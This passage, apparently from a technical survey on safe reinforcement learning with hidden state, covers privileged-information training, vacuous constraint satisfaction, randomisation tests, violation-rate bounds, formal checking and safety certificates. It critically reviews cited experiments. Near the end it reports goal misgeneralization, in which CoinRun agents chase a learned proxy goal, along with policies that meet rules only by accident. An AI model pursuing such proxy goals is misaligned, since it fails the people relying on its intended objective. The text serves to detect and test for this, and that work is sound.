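The predictor looked accurate, with its output on the same side of the threshold as the reference value in 98% of steps over two days. But Liu and colleagues calculated the reference with the controller's own risk formula, using the next glucose reading in place of the predicted one. The comparison therefore tests how well the controller predicts the next reading. It doesn't test whether the formula measures the danger to the patient.

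The second test used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot collects reward and is penalised for unsafe behaviour. The robot received only limited local observations.

| Method | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost | PointCircle reward | PointCircle cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, without a safety constraint | 11.37 | 109.87 | 25.15 | 278.48 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | −0.12 | 25.67 | 4.23 | 61.26 |
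| Projection-based CPO | −0.73 | 5.67 | 3.13 | 51.65 |
| Belief-space planner | −0.71 | 101.50 | 9.53 | 237.23 |
| Risk gating | 5.39 | 36.93 | 10.86 | 106.47 |

Risk gating cut the cost by more than 60% and the reward by more than half compared with PPO. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it earned the most reward per unit of cost, but that ratio does not show whether a policy keeps to a limit. Their normalised costs are the raw costs divided by 25, a customary limit in these environments. Risk gating's cost was about one and a half times that limit in the first task and four times in the second. Of the eleven methods they compared, only projection-based CPO stayed under 25 in the first task, with a negative reward, and none did in the second. Two other baselines have results identical to the last digit in both tasks, which suggests a copying error.

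### Features available only during training

A simulator's full state is available during training, so a designer can train an agent with privileged features, which are hidden features the agent will later act without. Many such methods use an actor-critic design, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from the critic's estimates which actions turned out better than expected. Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use privileged features.

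Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that this leaves the actor's goal unchanged. Let h be the agent's history and i any privileged signal that depends on the hidden state. The critic's estimates for the different values of i average out to the ordinary value of an action:

Σ P(i | h) · Q(h, i, a) = Q(h, a), summed over all i.

The actor receives only h, so on average its updates are the same as with an ordinary critic. When the door sign is blank, a critic that knows the guest's age values beer at 1 for an adult and 0 for a minor. The actor receives the same h in both cases, so its updates reflect the average, 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7, and it learns to serve beer to everyone.

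Giving the critic the guest's age removes the noise in the reward for beer, which otherwise varies from guest to guest with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so that the critic needs many guests to estimate its mean. The actor can therefore learn its best policy sooner, but that policy still fails with 30% of guests. More privileged information is not always better. Ebi and colleagues found that a critic given well-chosen signals could match or beat one given the full state.

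Copying a teacher that reads the hidden features is riskier. A teacher who knows the guests' ages serves beer to the 70% who are adults and juice to the rest. A student that imitates these choices without knowing the ages randomly serves beer 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is worse than the 0.7 it would get by always serving beer. The student can also fail to learn to gather information. A cart that knows where the pit is has no reason to scan for it, so a student that copies this cart won't scan either and has to guess at the fork.

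In *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how its surroundings will change, and practises on runs that the model simulates. The actor receives only 64 × 64 pixel images from the robot's camera. During training, a second world model learns from privileged features such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. These features also feed the critics and the networks that predict rewards and costs. Huang and colleagues also train the image-based model to match the internal representation of a version that receives both the images and the privileged features. After training, only the image-based model and the actor remain.

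The third use contributed the most. Without it, the agent did only slightly better than one trained without privileged features. This fits the theory, because the matching step helps the network extract information that the images already contain, such as a visible hazard that is hard to recognise. Some of the privileged features, such as the robot's previous actions, are already in its history.

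Huang and colleagues set a limit of 2 on the average total cost of an episode of 1,000 steps. On Safety-Gymnasium, a later version of Safety Gym, they report that the agent satisfied the constraint with a cost near zero. Their tables disagree about this:

| Task | Cost, in the test of two ways to imagine runs | Cost, in the comparison with copying a teacher | Cost, in the comparison with methods that learn no world model |
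|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 0.73 | 1.31 | – |
| CarGoal1 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | – | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| PointButton1 | – | 2.01 | 12.5 |

The agent meets the limit or barely exceeds it in every task in the first two columns, but it exceeds the limit in three of the four tasks in the last column. Even an average cost of 1 could mean one unsafe step in every episode, so these averages don't measure how many episodes were free of violations. In PointButton1, where PIGDreamer earned no more than the agent without privileged features, giving the actor those features directly did not help, so something other than missing information must have limited the agent there.

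Guard, the second benchmark, has robots with legs. The figures below are averages over its three tasks.

| Method | What it does with the privileged features | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | nothing | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Distill | copies a teacher that reads them | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| Informed-Dreamer | learns to reconstruct them from observations | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | feeds them to critics, predictors and an additional exploring actor | 3.38 | 4.67 |
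| PIGDreamer | feeds them to critics and predictors, and matches representations | 10.68 | 4.59 |

PIGDreamer more than doubled the reward but did not reduce the cost. Most of the remaining cost comes from the humanoid robot, whose cost per episode was 10.56 with privileged features and 10.8 without. The method that copies a teacher had the lowest reward and by far the highest cost, as the example of the imitating robot suggests.

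Huang and colleagues support their design with a theorem that the best value computed from the true state, averaged over the agent's belief, is at least as high as the best value computed from the belief. They conclude that privileged features lead to better policies, but only an agent that knows the state when it acts can achieve the higher value. With the blank sign, that value is 1, while no policy of the real robot does better than 0.7. They also conclude that an agent without privileged features underestimates its risks, which doesn't follow either. The inequality holds because the agent maximizes value, and since it minimizes costs, the inequality reverses for them. An agent that knows the guests' ages can avoid every violation, while one that doesn't will commit at least 0.3 per guest on average.

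### Comparisons that change what the agent can perceive

The restraining-bolt experiments did not vary how much the agent's features reveal, but some work on world models has done so. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, compared sensors on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The basic policy left the pan where it was, and a learned safety filter was supposed to lift it in time. A filter that received both ordinary and infrared camera images prevented overheating in all 20 trials, while one that received only ordinary images failed in 85% of trials.

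In the second task, the arm had to tip an opaque bottle, which might be empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The camera shows a spill clearly, but only after it happens, just as the automaton state shows that a guest is a minor only after the robot has served the beer. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model using only the camera estimated the probability of a spill at below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received signals from a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake once.

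Kim and colleagues then used the infrared images as privileged features, which they report made the camera-only robot safer but also more cautious. The infrared images can help after training because overheated wax has often visibly melted, and the network can learn to use that as a clue. For the rice bottle, they instead set the controller's caution according to how accurately the model predicts spills. Caution works there because never tipping the bottle satisfies the constraint.

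*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that differ in what they retain from an image. A robot pushes a ball, and an action counts as a hazard if the ball then touches a wall or a block. The block's position appears only in the camera image, so a filter can react to the block only if its internal representation keeps that position. The study set each filter to let through about the same share of all hazards. The filter that ignored the block met this limit but let through a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused. In an extreme case, if walls caused 950 of 1,000 hazards and the block caused 50, a filter could let through exactly 5% of all hazards while stopping none of those caused by the block.

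## Testing whether satisfaction is reliable or accidental

Like the filter that ignored the block, a trained policy can meet its target by accident, because something about the training runs kept it from ever breaking the rule. The training reward doesn't reveal this, so the designer has to test for it.

### Two policies with the same reward

Suppose an adult and a minor sit at two tables, and during training the minor always sits at table 1. The robot cannot perceive age. The constraint is the alcohol rule, and the bolt gives a reward of r at the end of each evening without a violation. The robot could learn either of these policies:

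| Policy | Table 1 | Table 2 | Reward per training evening | Violations if the minor is equally likely to sit at either table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table policy | soft drink | beer | r | on half of the evenings |
| Soft-drink policy | soft drink | soft drink | r | never |

The two policies earn the same reward on every training evening, so more training would not separate them. Exploration doesn't help either, because the robot is never penalized for beer at table 2. If beer also earned a small task reward, the robot would prefer the table policy. The 2019 simulated cocktail party also had fixed seats, so its results do not show which kind of policy the robot learned.

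The independence condition gives no protection here. As long as the minor always sits at table 1, the seat determines the guest's age, so the condition holds and the table policy is optimal. But the proof applies only to the environment that produced the training runs.

The agent can also create a misleading correlation itself. Suppose the robot always serves table 1 first, and its input includes the number of deliveries so far. It could then learn "soft drink first, beer second" without using the table. If someone blocks the way to table 1 and the robot starts at table 2, the minor gets the beer, even though nobody has changed seats. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding and cites agents that relied on timers or their own previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such shortcuts as working only on the paths the agent usually follows. To find them, a tester has to start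 the robot in situations its policy would not reach.

### Rules that never came into play

A policy can also satisfy a rule because the situation the rule addresses never arises, as with the robot that settled on beer because all its guests in training were adults. In model checking, this is called vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines a property as vacuous if part of it doesn't affect whether the system satisfies the property. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as a standard step.

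One test checks whether the rule's precondition ever occurs in a run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a run vacuous if the precondition never occurs. The alcohol rule is equivalent to □(minor → ¬alcohol), so a run is vacuous if it satisfies □¬minor. Such a run contains no delivery to a minor, so it provides no evidence about how the robot treats minors.

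Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, extended the idea to learned policies. One example uses FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

◇goal ∧ □¬hole ∧ □(act → ◇reset),

so an agent that enters the cell labelled *act* must later visit the cell labelled *reset*. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through both cells, and the other avoids *act*. To test whether the reset mattered, Bacchiani makes it impossible, which turns the last part of the formula into □¬act. The path that avoids *act* still satisfies the new formula, so the reset rule did no work there.

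The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs that still satisfy the altered formula. Bacchiani compares it with the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could have. In FrozenLake that minimum is 0, because the path through *act* and *reset* is available. An agent that always avoids *act* scores 1, although the environment does not force it to. If the minimum were 1, no sufficiently successful policy could exercise the rule.

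Applying the same test to the alcohol rule shows what it can and cannot detect:

| Training run | Does the rule still hold if every item counts as alcoholic (□¬minor)? | Does it still hold if every guest counts as a minor (□¬alcohol)? |
|---|---|---|
| Beer for two adults, no minors present | yes | no |
| Soft drink for the minor, beer for the adult | no | no |
| Soft drinks for both | no | yes |

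The test correctly flags the party without minors. But it does not flag the table policy, because both parts of the rule mattered in training. It also flags the soft-drink policy, the only reliable one, because that policy complies regardless of anyone's age. A vacuity score therefore measures which parts of a rule the runs exercised, and a cautious policy can score high.

### When the easiest path already complies

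The task can also keep the agent away from violations. Suppose the soft drinks are by the kitchen door, the wine is at the back, and the robot gets more reward for faster deliveries. "Take the nearest drink" and "take a soft drink" then produce the same behaviour. If someone moves the wine to the door, a robot that takes the nearest drink will serve wine to minors.

Randomising the seats doesn't expose this, since the robot serves soft drinks to everyone wherever they sit. The tester has to move the bottles, or otherwise make a violation the easier option. Training a second robot on the task reward alone also helps. If that robot complies in the original layout too, compliance there is no evidence that the bolt had any effect.

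Comparing robots trained with a stronger and a weaker formula is less informative. When the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the formula, as in Bacchiani's setting, any policy that satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1 is optimal for both. A difference between the trained robots may then only reflect how the learner chose among equally good policies. For example, the soft-drink policy earns the full reward under both "never serve alcohol" and "never serve alcohol to a minor", so two robots trained under these rules could behave identically, although only the second rule allows beer for adults. Bacchiani reports that comparing two independent objectives does detect the influence of training.

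### Randomising the hidden fluents

A direct way to test whether satisfaction depends on a correlation is to break the correlation. The tester stops all learning, draws the hidden fluents at random in each episode, independently of the agent's features, and uses the automaton to evaluate the runs. In the example, this means seating the minor by coin toss.

The satisfaction rate under randomisation needs two comparisons. A drop from the training rate shows that the policy relied on the correlation. The best rate that any policy could reach without the hidden information shows whether the policy is to blame. The table adds a second constraint, under which the robot must give the adult a beer and the minor a soft drink:

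| Policy and constraint | Rate in training | Rate with random seats | Best possible rate without knowing ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table policy, alcohol rule | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft-drink policy, alcohol rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Table policy, right drink for each guest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table policy drops to 0.5 under both constraints, but the remedies differ. Under the alcohol rule, training with random seats would be enough, because a better policy exists. Under the other constraint, no policy can exceed 0.5, by the bound for situations that look alike, so the designer has to give the robot more information or change the constraint.

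Some fluents depend on the agent's own action, such as whether it has just handed over alcohol, and the tester must not change these. Other hidden properties affect what the agent perceives, so changing them changes its features too. In Breakout, a tester could start games with the same ball, paddle and automaton state but different bricks, though the bricks will affect the ball's path once it moves.

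Full randomisation can also be too severe, because it can break a correlation that would have lasted. If the real venue has a children's table, for example, the table policy works there. A more informative test varies the probability c that the minor sits at table 1. The table policy breaks the rule on a fraction 1 − c of evenings, so the designer can decide how reliable the seating has to be.

### How many clean runs are enough

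Even a policy that never fails a test may fail later. Suppose it violates the constraint with probability p in each episode. The probability of no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A hundred clean episodes therefore bound the violation rate at about 3%, and a thousand at about 0.3%. Bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean episodes.

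The episodes must be relevant. If minors attend only 100 of 1,000 test evenings, the bound for evenings with a minor is 3%, not 0.3%. The episodes must also be independent. A thousand evenings that all use the same randomly chosen seating plan provide only one test of how the policy performs across plans.

The bound also fails if the designer uses the same episodes to choose the policy and to test it. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies for 100 episodes each, and each policy violates the constraint in 3% of episodes. Each has a probability of about 0.05 of showing no violations, so the probability that at least one shows none is about 0.62. The designer therefore needs new episodes to test the chosen policy.

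Most importantly, the bound covers only the distribution tested. The table policy would pass a million evenings with the minor at table 1, but ten evenings with random seats would reveal a violation with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%. If no situation becomes more than k times as common in a new distribution, the violation rate grows by a factor of at most k, so k times the original bound still holds. But if the minor sat at table 2 on 1% of test evenings and sits there on half of the real ones, k is 50, and a bound of 0.3% becomes 15%. If a situation arises in use but never occurred in testing, no k is large enough.

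### Checking the policy against a model

Formal verification can cover every run, including rare ones, once the designer has the model linking s to ℓ that De Giacomo and colleagues could leave out for learning. The designer then fixes the policy π and calculates the probability f of ever reaching a failure state from each configuration:

f(s, ℓ, q) = Σ P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) · f(s′, ℓ′, q′), with a = π(s, q) and q′ the automaton's next state,

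where the sum covers all s′ and ℓ′. The value of f is 1 in failure states and 0 at the end of a run without a violation. If the policy is random, the formula also averages over its actions.

Checking a given policy is much easier than finding one. The checker can track the fluents directly and doesn't need belief supports, because the policy's choices are already fixed. For a memoryless policy in a finite world, the check involves one linear equation per configuration. A policy that uses a recurrent network is harder to check, because the network's hidden state becomes part of the configuration.

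Bacchiani calculates satisfaction probabilities exactly in small worlds where the labels are functions of the state. The designer of a restraining bolt has to supply the link between the labels and the state, and the result is accurate only if that link is. Given a model in which the minor always sits at table 1, the checker will correctly calculate a violation probability of 0 for the table policy, even if the minor sometimes sits elsewhere in reality.

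For a prohibition, the designer can avoid guessing by using a model that allows every combination that might occur. If the model allows a minor at either table, the table policy fails the check and the soft-drink policy passes. The proof for the soft-drink policy requires only that its drinks contain no alcohol, regardless of seating. Policies that rely on a correlation are harder to verify because they need a model of that correlation.

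### A safety certificate when the cause is hidden

A designer without a model might use records of how people did the same job. This can mislead if those people perceived something that the records leave out. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give an example with a hidden variable that has two equally likely values. Under one value, a certain action is always safe at the next step, and under the other it is safe with probability 0.1. The person in the records perceives the variable and takes the action only when it is safe, so it looks 100% safe. A controller that takes it without perceiving the variable is safe with probability

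0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

In the same way, the records of a careful human waiter contain no beer served to a minor, so beer looks safe for everyone.

Jing and Nakahira's certificate is a condition that an action must meet before the controller may take it, and it rests on two main assumptions. First, the observable state must show whether the system is currently safe, so that only the cause of danger is hidden. A restrained agent meets this assumption if it receives q, which shows when the automaton has reached a failure state. Second, given the current observable state, the hidden variable must be independent of the past. A patch of ice that affects one step can fit this assumption, but the guest's age in the door-sign world does not, because the sign revealed it earlier.

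The method starts from a reference policy π. Let Q(x, k, u) be the probability that the system stays safe for the remaining k steps if the controller takes action u in state x and then follows π. The controller may take u only if

Q(x, k, u) ≥ Σ π(u′ | x) · Q(x, k, u′), summed over all actions u′.

The action must be at least as safe as π's average choice. Some action always qualifies, because the safest action is at least as safe as the average. Each permitted action also keeps the expected safety probability from falling, so if π would stay safe from the start with probability above 1 − ε, the controller does too.

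Jing and Nakahira prove a stronger guarantee than they state. For each time t, the stated guarantee covers safety from t onwards if the controller acts until t and π then takes over. Because their proof freezes a run at its first violation, it also shows that the controller completes the whole run safely with probability above 1 − ε. Both versions require a safe enough reference policy. If no policy without the hidden information is safe with probability above 0.7, the method cannot certify 0.8.

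The designer must also estimate Q from the misleading records. Jing and Nakahira describe one correction that requires observing an intermediate variable through which the action has its whole effect. Brake pressure might be such a variable if the records include it and the pedal affects the car only through it.

The certificate was tested on a simulated car that must obey a changing speed limit on a road whose slipperiness it cannot observe. The recorded drivers could observe it and braked harder when the road was slippery. The controller accelerated as much as the certificate allowed, with ε = 0.2 and runs of 10 steps. Over 100 simulations of 100 runs each, it met the safety target, while a standard method (a control barrier function) that used the records without correcting for what the drivers could observe did not.

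This result supports the theorem but tests little of what would be difficult in practice. Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased estimate of Q instead of making it learn one from the records. The slipperiness met the independence assumption by design, since its probabilities depended only on the car's position. The target also allowed a violation in one run out of five.

### When the agent could see the relevant feature

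The best-known experiments on accidental success involve no hidden features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

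Other tests showed how hard it is to predict which goal an agent has learned. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, so a designer who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

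The coin was on the screen, so a policy using only the agent's inputs could have collected it in every level. The agent failed because training never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. More varied training can fix this, and placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. For the restrained robot, seating the minor at random during training would eliminate the table policy but could not teach the robot to recognise the minor.

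A little variety isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. In two of its three maze games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%. The paper also proves that if the share is no larger than the learner's margin of error, a policy with the wrong goal can count as good enough. For example, if the minor sits at table 2 on 1% of training evenings and the bolt's reward is 1, the table policy earns 0.99 on average. A learner that stops within 0.01 of the best reward may keep that policy.

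The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between what the best policy for a level would earn there and what the current policy earns. With the minor at table 2, the table policy has a regret of 1, so a program that looks for high regret would keep seating the minor there until the robot changed its policy. In the experiments, the most flexible version, with exact regret values, was robust at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. When regret was estimated from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

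Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the agent observes which level it is in. When features are hidden, the guarantee weakens by the smallest regret a single policy can achieve. If each guest must get the right drink, the bound for look-alike situations implies that the robot's regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two seatings, however the program chooses the training levels.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents on one goal after another, each goal being to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then gave the agents 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that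 no longer earned a reward. If the same happens with restrained agents, a robot retrained under a new bolt may keep habits from the old one, so its tests should also include situations from its earlier training.
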